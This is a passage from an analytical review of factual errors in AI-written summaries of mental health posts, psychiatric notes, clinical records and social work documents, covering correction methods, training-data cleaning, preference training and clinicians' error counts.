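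In one failed repair, the summary of an attack mixed up the number of dead and the number in critical condition. The corrector replaced 147 with the right figure, 19, but did not change the next phrase, so the corrected summary referred to 19 people "including 142 students".

Training a corrector on more varied errors may help. *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) used language models to fill gaps in summaries with alternative wording, which produces mistakes that a simple swap can't. The resulting corrector made summaries from nine models more consistent with their sources. But it often rewrote correct summaries too, so its developers advise running an error detector before correction, to choose which summaries need it, and again afterwards, to catch new mistakes.

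### Scores before and after correction

Qian and colleagues compared four summarisers on MentSum. The FactCC scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Summariser | ROUGE-1 | FactCC before correction | FactCC after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART without guidance | 0.288 | 87.74 | 88.40 |
| Guided by highlighted sentences | 0.300 | 87.65 | 87.98 |
| Guided by terms alone | 0.304 | 89.05 | 89.22 |
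| Guided by sentences containing terms | 0.306 | 90.12 | 90.62 |

The "highlighted sentences" are ones that a general extractive program selected as important. Guidance with these sentences brought the summaries closer to the TL;DRs in wording but didn't raise the FactCC score. Guidance with the sentences containing mental health terms raised it by 2.38 points, and correction added another 0.50. The researchers give a single score for each system with no margin of error, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

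The corrector changed 10.3% of the summaries from the best system, or about 125 if that figure covers the whole test set of 1,215. The average summary has 53 tokens, and 92.8% of the changed summaries gained three or fewer new ones. An unchanged summary keeps its score, so a rise of half a point overall means the changed summaries gained about five points on average. The overall rise is equivalent to six summaries going from certainly wrong to certainly right.

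Nobody counted the errors by hand, so the paper can't establish whether nine in ten summaries were free of errors. If they were, it would be good that the corrector made so few changes. Qian and colleagues suspect that it misses complex errors because it was trained on only four minor kinds.

### The four printed examples

The paper includes four posts with their summaries and corrections. Qian and colleagues show only parts of the posts to protect the writers, so a statement that seems unsupported may have had support in a passage they left out.

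In the antidepressant example, the summary said the second course of Prozac lasted six to eight months, which was the length of the gap before it. The corrector changed this to the right length, 18 months. But the summary now contains two 18-month courses, and the visible text supports only one. The model may have given the second course's length to the first course and the gap's length to the second, in which case the corrector fixed only one of two errors, as it did with the 142 students.

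The guidance may even have contributed to this mistake. The sentence that mentions six to eight months also mentions anxiety, which is on the list. The sentence that mentions 18 months seems to contain no listed term, so the second encoder probably received the wrong duration but not the right one.

The corrector left a more serious error at the end of the same summary. In the post, a psychiatrist suggests going back on Prozac because the writer's anxiety is out of control, but in the summary the writer is already back on Prozac and the anxiety is out of control. This makes the reason for restarting the drug look like evidence that it isn't working. A prescriber who believed the summary might raise the dose or try another drug for someone who may not have restarted Prozac. The writer's TL;DR mentions going back for a third round, so the writer may have accepted the advice, but it doesn't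 establish that they are already taking the tablets.

In the family example, the corrector replaced one pronoun, which changed the summary from the mother leaving the writer to the mother leaving the father. This is a real improvement, because a counsellor would respond quite differently to a young man whose mother was abandoning him.

The corrector did not restore the "probably" that went with her leaving, and it kept the description of the father as "suicidal". The post says that he has threatened to kill himself. His family heard the threat, whereas the writer can only infer his state of mind. Someone assessing the danger would want to ask when he made the threat, to whom and in what words, but wouldn't know to ask from the summary. The writer's TL;DR is blunt but keeps the threat. The summary also leaves out the mother's serious ill health, perhaps because general words for sickness aren't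 on a list of mental health problems.

In the therapy example, the corrector replaced "CBT" (cognitive behavioural therapy) with "Guidance" as the great way to start, which matches the post's wording. CBT appeared nowhere else in the summary, so the correction removed the writer's main recommendation and left only the fallback for people who can't afford or find CBT. The correction fixed the contradiction but introduced an omission, a type of error that FactCC doesn't measure.

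The last example is the most troubling. In the printed parts of the post, the writer has been depressed for years, and something unidentified has gone on for nearly ten. According to the summary, the writer has been in and out of mental institutions for ten years. The corrector shortened "for 10 years" to "for years". Qian and colleagues count this as fixing an inaccurate date, but the printed parts of the post don't mention an institution.

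If the rest of the post doesn't mention an admission either, the model invented a long history of psychiatric admissions and the corrector only made it vaguer how long that history was. A case manager who read about repeated admissions might well treat the writer as a higher risk, and a relative might be shocked. The corrector's training would not have taught it to delete the claim, because a swap never adds an admission where there was none.

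### A scorer trained on the same errors

To measure faithfulness, Qian and colleagues retrained FactCC on MentSum, using the 21,695 original TL;DRs as examples of correct summaries and the 25,940 damaged ones as examples of incorrect ones. They had trained the corrector on the same damaged summaries.

The experiment's main weakness is that the corrector learned to undo the same four kinds of swap that the scorer learned to penalise. A higher score after correction shows that some swap-like errors disappeared, but it is weak evidence about invented diagnoses, reversed denials or suggestions reported as facts. For example, the claim that the writer is already back on Prozac involves no swapped name, number, date or pronoun, so the scorer was unlikely to penalise it. The scorer also learned to treat every original TL;DR as correct, including those with conclusions that aren't in the post.

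The guided summariser never trained on damaged summaries, so the overlap is less of a problem for it and can't explain its gain of 2.38 points. But the same scorer measured that gain and misses the same errors, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, tested how well error detectors trained on artificial errors find real ones. They created the training errors by altering news summaries with swaps and negations like those of Kryściński and colleagues. The detectors were more than 90% accurate on new artificial errors. Accuracy fell to about 75% on real machine-written summaries that stayed close to the article's wording, and to between 51% and 54% on one-sentence summaries written mostly in new words, where guessing gives 50%. In the one-sentence summaries, 60% of BART's errors were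 additions, which swaps don't imitate.

MentSum's TL;DRs also use mostly new words, so its summaries may be closer to the difficult case. When Goyal and Durrett trained a detector on 2,000 summaries with errors marked by people, its accuracy rose to 79% on the one-sentence summaries but was only 56% on the other news collection. If a detector trained on one type of news summary works poorly on another, a scorer for disclosures probably needs people to mark errors in summaries of disclosures.

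### Cleaner training examples

Correction deals with errors after a model has made them. It may be better to stop teaching them. Goyal and Durrett used their detector to find unsupported words in the training summaries and then ignored those words during training:

Σₜ Mₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, X)

Here Mₜ is 1 if the source supports the word yₜ and 0 if it doesn't, so the model isn't trained to produce unsupported words. Like Qian and colleagues, they scored the result with their own detector, but also asked people to judge 50 summaries from each system. The average human rating for faithfulness rose from 37 to 47 out of 100.

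Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) cleaned the data by hand in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*. They used records from a Boston hospital, where doctors write a technical account of each stay and then plain-language instructions for the patient. The models had to write the instructions from the technical account. Two medical students in their final stage of training compared 100 of the doctors' instructions with the technical accounts and marked 286 statements that the accounts either contradicted or didn't support.

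Most of these were probably not mistakes, because a doctor who has met the patient knows things that one section of the record leaves out. But a model trained on them can learn to add details that its source doesn't support, just as a model trained on authors' TL;DRs can.

Hegselmann and colleagues removed or replaced the marked statements. They then trained Llama 2 70B on either the 100 original summaries or the 100 cleaned ones. They gave GPT-4 five original examples, five cleaned examples, or none. The students marked errors in the models' summaries of 20 other hospital stays without knowing which model had written each one.

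| Model and examples | Errors in 20 summaries | Medication additions | Contradictions | Key facts missing per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original | 52 | 9 | 3 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned | 31 | 1 | 4 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |

Training Llama 2 on cleaned summaries instead of the originals reduced its errors from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary and nearly eliminated its unsupported statements about medication. In a printed example, the version trained on the original summaries generated an instruction for the patient to increase a diabetes drug to a specific dose that wasn't in the record, while the version trained on cleaned summaries generated an instruction to keep taking their medicines as before.

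GPT-4 improved less, from 0.70 to 0.40 errors per summary. It did about as well with no examples as with cleaned ones, so cleaning mainly prevented the harm that the original examples caused. Contradictions didn't fall. Neither did the number of missing facts, which is unsurprising because deleting unsupported statements from the examples doesn't teach a model what to include. With only 20 hospital stays, differences of a few errors could easily be due to chance.

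### Preference training with an error detector

Cleaning by hand is slow, so *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for errors. A detector marks suspicious passages in a draft summary, and the model that wrote the draft revises them. These two steps repeat until the detector finds nothing more or the process reaches a fixed limit.

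Two detectors were tried. The first was MedCAT, a program that recognises medical terms, which flagged terms in the summary that had no counterpart in the source. The second was a model instructed to mark errors in medical summaries.

Repeated revision takes time, so the researchers also used it to produce training data. Each draft and its revision form a pair, in which the revision Y⁺ is the preferred summary and the draft Y⁻ the rejected one. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that maximises

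log σ( β log [P_θ(Y⁺ | X) / P₀(Y⁺ | X)] − β log [P_θ(Y⁻ | X) / P₀(Y⁻ | X)] )

where P₀ is the model before this training, P_θ is the model during it, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. Training raises the probability of the revised summary relative to that of the draft. Ordinary training only ever shows a model what to write. This method also shows it what not to write, though the detector decides which is which.

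Clinicians counted the errors without knowing which system had produced each summary. Two of them marked every summary from the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, and resolved their disagreements. The task and the hospital records came from Hegselmann and colleagues' collection.

| Method with Llama 3.1 8B | Unsupported additions | Contradictions | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
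| Training on doctors' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision with the model judge | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference training with MedCAT | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Ordinary training on the doctors' summaries nearly doubled the errors. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and unsupported medication statements from 1 to 8. The clinicians' ratings for fluency rose from 4.05 to 4.53 out of 5, while their ratings for consistency with the source fell from 4.08 to 3.03. A more fluent but less reliable summary is dangerous for someone who can't see the source. Training on MentSum may carry the same risk, because its TL;DRs also include unsupported additions.

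Asking the model to revise its work without a detector didn't help overall, because it removed six contradictions but introduced eight additions. Adding a detector gave better results, and preference training cut errors to about half the number made with instructions alone. Seethakantha and colleagues, with one clinician counting errors, report a similar drop for a smaller Llama model, from 26 to 13, and a slight one for Google's Gemma 3, from 15 to 13. With instructions only, GPT-5 made 36 errors and Llama 3.1 8B made 29. These counts don't show that GPT-5 is the worse summariser, since they don't allow for length and the clinicians rated its summaries more relevant (4.08 against 3.23).

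After preference training, additions fell from 21 to 7 but contradictions stayed at 8. MedCAT's design may partly explain this. It checks for terms that are missing from the source, so it should often miss a false statement that uses only terms found there. But revision with MedCAT left only one contradiction, so its design can't fully explain the result, and the counts are small enough that chance may have affected them.

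MedCAT's success is also odd. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested it as an error detector on machine-written summaries, only 3.4% of the passages it flagged were errors, and it found about a fifth of the errors present. It may have helped by steering the model towards the source's medical vocabulary, without correctly identifying many errors. This experiment still has an advantage over Qian and colleagues' because people, not the detector, counted the remaining errors.

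*AgenticSum* (2026) describes a related system for clinical records, which selects relevant text, writes a summary, checks it and revises the passages that fail the check. Selecting the input was not enough alone to control unsupported statements. This gives reason to doubt that guidance alone could make summaries of posts safe, even though it improved Qian and colleagues' scores more than correction did. The full system does not eliminate errors, and its developers acknowledge that it does not address subtle omissions.

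Neither Hegselmann and colleagues nor Seethakantha and colleagues tested their methods on disclosures, and Seethakantha and colleagues list summaries outside medicine as an open question. A hospital record is mostly about one patient and uses standard terms. If a summary of a forum post attributed a sister's bipolar disorder to the writer, MedCAT would find the term in both texts and flag nothing. It would also miss the error if a summary presented a medicine as current when the person had stopped taking it.

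Cleaned examples look easier to transfer to disclosures, because people can mark whatever matters in them, including whose symptom it is and whether it is past or present. Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators needed 12 to 18 minutes per summary, so marking 100 TL;DRs might take one person 20 to 30 hours. Besides deleting unsupported statements, annotators would need to add any threat or denial in the post that the TL;DR leaves out.

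## Clinicians' comparisons of machine text with the original

In two papers published in spring 2026, people with clinical training compared machine-written text with the original. Both papers tested old models: LLaMA 2 13B, which Meta released in July 2023, and a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Clinical Summaries of Social Media Timelines for Mental Health Monitoring*, by Klein, Song and colleagues, used real disclosures, but its main results are average ratings, which can't show what was wrong with a summary. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, by Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, sorted the errors into types and printed examples. However, its model rewrote psychiatrists' notes for patients to read, without condensing them or working from a patient's own words.

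### Summaries of TalkLife timelines

Klein and colleagues tested their systems on 30 randomly chosen TalkLife timelines. Timelines in the full collection average 35 posts, range from 12 to 124, and come from a forum used mainly by teenage girls struggling with self-harm. Three graduate students in clinical psychology wrote the human summaries, with one paragraph on the person's general mental state, one on how the person saw themselves and got on with others, and one on changes over time.

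The main machine summaries came from a three-step pipeline. *Combining Hierachical VAEs with LLMs for clinically meaningful timeline summarisation* (Song, Chim and colleagues, 2024) had introduced it two years earlier and published the first ratings of its summaries. First, LLaMA 2 marked phrases relevant to mental health, using three example timelines marked by the students. Next, a model condensed the posts into a short first-person "evidence summary", concentrating on the marked phrases. Finally, the chat version of LLaMA 2 turned the evidence summary into a third-person clinical summary by answering lists of questions about symptoms, treatment, suicide risk, relationships and changes in mood, and then merging its answers. The prompts included the instruction "You must not make anything up".

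In the third step, the model saw only the evidence summary, so it couldn't restore what the second step had dropped. If the second step garbled a sentence, the model treated the garbled version as the person's own words.

The researchers tried two ways of writing the evidence summary. One was to ask LLaMA 2 for a TL;DR in the user's voice. The other was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress text into a small set of numbers and then rebuild the text from them. Its training maximises

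E[log p(x | z)] − Σₗ KL( q(zₗ | x, z₁ … zₗ₋₁) ‖ p(zₗ | z₁ … zₗ₋₁) )

where x is a run of posts with a similar mood and z₁ to z₅ are five layers of numbers that represent it. The first term rewards numbers from which the network can rebuild the posts. The second penalises numbers that stray far from what the network expects of posts in general, with KL measuring the distance.

This formula does not involve summaries. To produce one, the researchers fed in a whole timeline and had the network generate text as if it were reconstructing a single run of posts. The results can be hard to read. One printed example contains a nonexistent word and several nonsensical sentences. The method also relied on people having already labelled the points where each user's mood changed.

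For comparison, a third system used neither the marked phrases nor the clinical questions and only prompted LLaMA 2 to summarise the posts for a therapist.

### Ratings by the students

The same three students then rated the summaries blind. For each timeline, a student read the posts and scored four summaries from 1 to 5: one by a fellow student and one from each system.

| Average rating | People | Pipeline with autoencoder | Pipeline with LLaMA 2 only | Simple prompt |
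|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 3.75 | 3.35 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| General usefulness | 3.63 | 3.28 | 3.38 | 2.55 |
| Usefulness on self-image and relationships | 3.45 | 3.33 | 3.48 | 2.23 |
| Usefulness on changes over time | 3.42 | 3.35 | 3.30 | 1.18 |

The human summaries scored clearly higher on factual consistency. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.92 against the autoencoder pipeline, 1.26 against the LLaMA-only pipeline and 0.82 against the simple prompt. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. None of the three gaps is likely to be due to chance. However, the gap with the autoencoder pipeline was only 0.40 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the effect is large partly because the raters gave most summaries similar scores.

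On the raters' scale, 3 meant a summary had several inaccuracies or omissions, and 4 meant it was largely accurate with minor ones. Both pipelines scored closer to 3 than to 4, so the description of machine summaries as "largely accurate" in the paper's abstract is generous. The students' own summaries also scored below 4. The abstract also mistakenly describes the autoencoder pipeline as more useful in general than the LLaMA-only pipeline, although the autoencoder pipeline scored lower (3.28 against 3.38).

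Because the scale combines inaccuracies with omissions, a rating of 3 could mean that a summary invented a diagnosis or that it left one out. Ratings also depend on how much the faults distort the overall picture, so a summary that replaced one antidepressant with another but was otherwise accurate might well score 4. Klein and colleagues report that the human summaries were better mainly in psychological interpretation and less so in factual details, but they don't count errors of either kind.

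The simple prompt scored higher on factual consistency than the LLaMA-only pipeline, although the difference could be due to chance. A vague summary contains few claims that a rater could mark as wrong, and the simple prompt's summaries were so vague about changes over time that their usefulness on that topic was close to the minimum. Detailed clinical questions made the summaries much more useful but may also have encouraged the model to make claims that the posts didn't support. A model asked about diagnosis or suicide risk is likely to answer, even if the person never mentioned the subject.

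The paper describes the autoencoder pipeline as substantially more faithful than the LLaMA-only one, but with only 30 timelines, the 0.27-point difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

A further weakness is that the three raters also wrote the human summaries. Nobody rated their own summary, but they had trained together on what a good summary should contain, so they probably looked for the same things in each other's work. They may also have recognised the machine summaries, some of which open with stock phrases such as "Based on the information provided". Either problem would favour the human summaries, but would not easily explain why one machine summary scored higher than another.

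### Unsupported diagnoses and missed features

Two clinicians who had not written any of the summaries compared them in detail for four timelines. Both pipelines occasionally made diagnostic inferences that the posts didn't support. Song and colleagues describe a case in which the LLaMA-only summary suggested post-traumatic stress disorder without substantial evidence. In the same case, both pipelines identified depression, self-harm and suicidal thoughts but missed a clear eating disorder. A therapist who relied on the LLaMA-only summary might prepare to discuss trauma and not ask about eating.

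The human summaries better explained how a person's difficulties were connected. In one case, the student described someone who wanted closeness, expected to be hurt because of an earlier experience, reacted with anger, and then turned to self-harm and despair. The machine summary described the same relationship in general terms. The student's version would be more useful for judging when this person is most at risk, because it connects the self-harm to conflict with a particular person.

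But the machine summaries also included relevant features that the human ones lacked. One described a person's aggressive communication and the times when they coped well, and the evaluators thought both could matter for treatment. The students may have left out such details to focus on the most important themes, or because they were tired. A model caught some signs of coping here, although the CLPsych systems had more trouble with those than with signs of distress. This evidence comes from only four timelines.

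Song and colleagues also print every system's summaries of one person's posts, reworded to protect the writer. The LLaMA evidence summary covers drinking, loneliness, school, low motivation and worries about appearance. It doesn't mention suicide, yet the clinical summary based on it lists "suicidal ideation" among the symptoms. The autoencoder summary of the same posts mentions neither suicide nor drinking.

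If the original posts included suicidal thoughts, the LLaMA summary was right by luck and the autoencoder summary left out a risk statement. If they didn't, the LLaMA summary reported a risk that wasn't there, an error that has also occurred in social work. Either way, a clinician might call this person today or not at all, depending on which pipeline the clinic bought.

Another system in the 2024 paper picked out key phrases and then filled in text around them. In the printed example, its clinical summary suggested borderline personality disorder and a higher risk of suicide, the latter based partly on remarks about feeling alone and lost. Its evidence summaries had little to do with the posts. They scored 0.21 on an automatic measure of how well the posts supported them, compared with 0.63 for the two main pipelines.

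Despite this, the system's clinical summaries scored 0.95 for consistency with the expert summaries, about the same as the other pipelines. CLPsych later used essentially the same measure. The simple prompt scored lowest, at 0.93, although the students rated its summaries as more factually consistent than the LLaMA-only ones.

A summary can score well on this measure by being too general to conflict with anything. One printed summary opens with depression, anxiety and low self-esteem, which would fit a large share of the people on a mental health forum. Klein and colleagues used ROUGE-1 to measure how much the summaries of different people overlapped. The average overlap was 0.28 between two human summaries and 0.47 or 0.48 between two from the same pipeline. A counsellor would struggle to decide whom to contact first from a list of such summaries.

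### Psychiatrists' notes rewritten for patients

In several countries, patients can read their clinicians' notes, but these are full of abbreviations and technical terms. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 63 notes, each about a different patient, in plain and sensitive language. Nineteen psychiatrists in one German hospital's outpatient units had written the notes. A program translated them into English, and two people with psychiatric experience checked the translations. Three psychiatrists then compared the rewritten notes with the originals and grouped the errors into five types: clinical misinterpretation, attribution errors, content distortion, misread abbreviations and terms, and errors of sentence structure.

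In the most serious clinical misinterpretation, the model rewrote "No suicidality" as a statement that the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts". To a psychiatrist, suicidality covers thoughts, intentions and behaviour, so the rewritten note no longer rules out intentions or behaviour. It could be true of a patient who attempted suicide last week but truthfully reports no suicidal thoughts today. The psychiatrist would never have written "No suicidality" about that patient. The next clinician to read the rewritten note can't tell whether anyone considered plans or recent attempts.

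The rewriting also changed whose judgement the note records. "No suicidality" is a psychiatrist's assessment, which may draw on the patient's behaviour and history as well as their answers. "Does not express" describes only what the patient disclosed, and patients sometimes hide suicidal thoughts.

This error would be hard to catch by looking for false statements. A patient with no suicidal thoughts, intentions or behaviour has no suicidal thoughts, so the original fully supports the new sentence. In this sense the rewritten note is faithful, but it omits intentions and behaviour. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues report no omission errors, but only because they classified this omission as a misinterpretation.

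A summary of a forum post could easily make the opposite mistake. People usually write about suicide in everyday words, and a model summarising for a clinician may replace them with technical ones. If "I'm not thinking about suicide" becomes "no suicidality", the summary also rules out plans and attempts, which the writer never mentioned, and gives the clinician reassurance that the post doesn't support.

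In a 2026 interview study, *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, an AI scribe (a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes) converted a question about hearing voices into "denied auditory hallucinations". The study describes this as an accurate translation, but auditory hallucinations also include music, footsteps and other sounds, so the note records a slightly broader denial than the patient gave.

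A second misinterpretation concerned sleep. One patient felt that she was sleeping but didn't look at the clock. In the rewritten note, she felt that she was not sleeping and avoided looking at the clock. A reader might suspect insomnia, which she had not reported.

The printed example of an attribution error comes from a note about a patient whose mother visited every day. The patient found it difficult to set boundaries but had managed to. The rewritten note attributed this difficulty to the patient's father. The original sentence leaves out its subject, as clinicians' notes often do, and the model filled in the wrong person. Forum posts leave out subjects too ("couldn't cope, went home").

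Content distortion includes speculation and added emotion. One note listed a few points from a phone call: the patient had forgotten an appointment and apologised, and their doctor was going on holiday. The model added that the holiday might affect the patient's care and turned the apology into an expression of regret. Neither change would do much harm here, but similar changes could make a passing remark about a bad day sound like a crisis.

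The clearest medication error was a misread abbreviation. A psychiatrist had prescribed escitalopram, an antidepressant, as "20mg n3", where "n3" is the package size. The rewritten note changed this to 20 mg three times a day, which would triple the dose for a patient who normally takes one tablet a day. The instruction looks normal because many medicines are taken three times a day, and the note was rewritten for the patient, who is the person most likely to act on it.

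Translation may have contributed to this error. The package code is German, but the sentence given to the model was in English. The model might have interpreted the code correctly in the original German.

In another note, the model changed psychotherapy to physical therapy. The researchers explain this as a misreading of "PT", but the original they print spells out "psychotherapy", so it isn't clear which version the model received. Either way, a reader of the new note would not know that the patient was having psychotherapy and finding it helpful.

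In the published example of a sentence-structure error, a psychiatrist had noted, as a sign of improvement, that a patient's urge to punish themselves had gone and that they had stopped a particular form of self-harm. The model split this into two sentences. Every word is correct, but the second sentence, read alone, could describe a patient who has abandoned a prescribed treatment. A relative who read it might unknowingly urge the patient to resume the self-harm.

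### Error counts, agreement and instructions

All three psychiatrists also coded 20 randomly selected notes so that the researchers could count the errors. They found 134, or 6.7 per note.

| Type of error | Errors | Notes affected, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical misinterpretation: psychiatric terms | 14 | 12 |
| Clinical misinterpretation: symptoms | 15 | 9 |
| Attribution | 10 | 8 |
| Content distortion: speculation | 55 | 19 |
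| Content distortion: added emotion | 13 | 7 |
| Abbreviations and terms | 12 | 10 |
| Sentence structure | 15 | 11 |

The rewritten notes in the full set average 122 words, so this is about one error per 18 words. The psychiatrists didn't grade the errors by severity, so a "supportive conversation" that became a "compassionate" one counts as much as the wrong instruction for escitalopram. The researchers present the counts as a description of these 20 notes, not as an estimate of how often such errors occur.

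The psychiatrists also disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.64. The formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 0.64 means that the raters still disagreed 36% as much as they would have by chance, and researchers commonly ask for at least 0.67. Each of the remaining 43 notes went to only some of the psychiatrists, so the larger set doesn't help to settle the disagreements. The individual examples are more reliable evidence than the total, because readers can compare the two versions for themselves.

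Speculation was the most common type of error, appearing in 19 of the 20 notes, even though the prompt told GPT-3.5 Turbo to include only information and judgements that the note stated and to keep the original wording of assessments where possible. The prompt also asked for empathetic language and easy reading, which are hard to produce from a few bullet points without adding something. The model appears to have followed the request for warmth more closely than the ban on additions. LLaMA 2 was also told not to invent anything but still produced unsupported diagnoses, so such instructions were not a sufficient safeguard in either study.

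### Condensed interviews

The rewritten notes had 39% more words than the originals. Expanding a text gives a model many opportunities to add things and little need to leave anything out, so the mix of errors may be quite different when a model condenses. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this from spoken accounts. Volunteers and hospital staff in Berlin acted as psychiatric patients in six interviews. A smartphone program recorded and transcribed each interview, had GPT-4 condense it in segments of about five minutes, and filled in a report form. The interviewer also wrote a report. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the program.

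Raters with psychiatric training checked both reports against the recording, using a list of 209 yes-or-no items.

| Average per interview | Interviewers' reports | GPT-4 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| F1 score | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Items left out | 6.3 | 33.5 |
| Items the recording did not support | 7.0 | 13.2 |

GPT-4's reports left out about two and a half times as many items as they added. The difference in additions between GPT-4 and the interviewers could be due to chance, but the difference in omissions was far too large for that. The problem is clearer from the F1 score than from accuracy, because most of the 209 items don't apply to a given patient, and accuracy counts leaving those out as correct. F1 combines the share of reported items that are right with the share of true items that are reported. Working back from these averages, GPT-4's reports included a little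 under half of what they should have, and the interviewers' reports about nine-tenths.

GPT-4 did best on plain facts. It matched the recordings perfectly on family history, which is encouraging because a summary can easily assign a relative's illness to the patient. The psychopathology part of the report covers mood, thinking, memory and suicidal thoughts. GPT-4 did much worse there, with an F1 score of 0.50 compared with 0.94 for the interviewers. Its reports also included guesses about disturbances of movement, which nobody can detect from a transcript.

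In one error, GPT-4's report gave the wrong reason for a prescription. A patient had switched from sertraline to mirtazapine, another antidepressant, because of stomach trouble, and had slept better since. The report listed sleep problems as the reason for the mirtazapine, but the patient was taking it for depression. A doctor who later learned that the patient was sleeping well might see no reason to continue the drug.

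Other errors began in the transcript. The program got the names of medicines wrong, producing "metazapine" and "Zuprexa". One patient's relationship had ended five or six months earlier, around the time her depression began, but the transcript had years instead of months. GPT-4's report matched the transcript, so it was wrong about the patient and missed a likely trigger for her illness. Another patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards in a test of concentration, but the transcript had two of the five letters wrong, so he appeared to have failed.

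The interviewers made mistakes too. One wrote that a patient had remembered all three words in a memory test. The recording showed that the patient hadn't, and GPT-4's report was correct.

Six interviews with people acting as patients can't give reliable error rates, and real patients are probably harder to follow. But GPT-4 had to condense a long conversation, as a helpline summariser does, so the many omissions in this study are more relevant to summaries of disclosures than the reported lack of omissions in the rewritten notes.

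### Newer models

Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues expect newer models to make fewer attribution errors and distort less content. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* compared their model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with its successor, GPT-4, by having experts review both models' summaries of 100 visits. The review article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports the results.

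| Share of summaries | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Free of errors | 10% | 33% |
| With inaccurate statements | 36% | 10% |
| With unsupported additions | 64% | 42% |
| With clinically relevant omissions | 50% | 47% |

With GPT-4, inaccurate statements fell by almost three-quarters and additions by about a third, but omissions hardly fell. Its summaries were also about a third shorter (a median of 235 words against 370), which left less room for additions. If psychiatric text followed the same pattern, a better model might interpret "n3" correctly but still reduce "No suicidality" to a statement about suicidal thoughts alone.

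GPT-4 is more than three years old. GPT-5 is newer, but Seethakantha and colleagues tested it on non-psychiatric hospital records. The study of AI scribes in psychiatric consultations is recent, but it collected impressions and didn't count errors. Its participants valued reminders of questions they had forgotten to ask, including questions about risk. They also reported a note that wrongly described a patient's mood as "euphoric". In a real record, that word could suggest mania and lead a prescriber to reconsider an antidepressant.

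Most results for newer models on disclosures are automated scores, and *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026) warns that "automated scores without clinical anchors may overstate progress". People have checked summaries from *CliniCIRCA* (2026), but it reconstructs patients' timelines from hospital records, not personal disclosures. In the 2026 CLPsych competition, people judged one task, in which systems described patterns that recurred across many sequences of posts. One team, in *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026* (2026), used the older and much smaller Llama 3.2 3B for that task, although it used the recent model Qwen3.5 to summarise individual timelines.

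## Reports from summarisers in everyday use

Social workers now use AI tools to write up their conversations, and many phone owners see a short summary of their messages before reading them. Users of both kinds of product have described summaries that invented a suicide risk. These reports come from ordinary use, but nobody collected them systematically enough to count the errors.

### A false record of suicidal thoughts

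In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, published *Scribe and prejudice?*, a report on AI transcription tools in social work. These tools transcribe a recorded conversation and then draft an official document from the transcript. The researchers held 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation concerned with legal rights in social care. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Institute, said in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools. The rest were council managers and experts from industry and universities.

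The tools were already widely used. Parker (2026), the Institute's associate director, wrote in an article also called *Scribe and prejudice* that 85 local authorities used one such tool in 2025. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* gives the same figure for Magic Notes, made by Beam.

Social workers had good reasons to like the summarisers. Parker says they spend only about 20% of the working week face to face with the people they support. Some told the interviewers that the tools had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes now and then. A few could work normal office hours for the first time in years. One used the time she saved to message children about ordinary things, such as how school had gone. Many also felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to take notes, and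 being more present could make it easier for someone to talk to them about suicidal thoughts.

*Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work, reports that one social worker found a tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had "at no point" talked about suicidal thoughts or plans. The social worker removed the false statement before the record went into the council's system. Parker refers to "false reports" of suicidal ideation, but Bruff described a single instance.

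If the social worker had missed the false statement, it could have affected the client for years. Newcastle City Council, which uses Magic Notes, states publicly that the tool's output informs care planning, assessments and follow-up actions. Asking the client about suicide would do little harm, but if the client denied ever having such thoughts, a colleague who took over the case might suspect them of hiding something because of what was in the file. If the client was a parent, the statement could also influence a decision about their child. People sometimes ask to see their files years later to make sense of their childhood, and the child might then read that their parent had been suicidal.

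Social workers also described less dramatic errors, such as misspelt names, the wrong people's names, and remarks about pets or the weather in children's records. Bruff gave the example of a document that mentioned such trivia when the social worker wanted it to cover the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child. Someone deciding whether to visit the family would need to know about the arguments. Parker adds that slight but persistent gender bias might be harder for a social worker to spot than a plain mistake.

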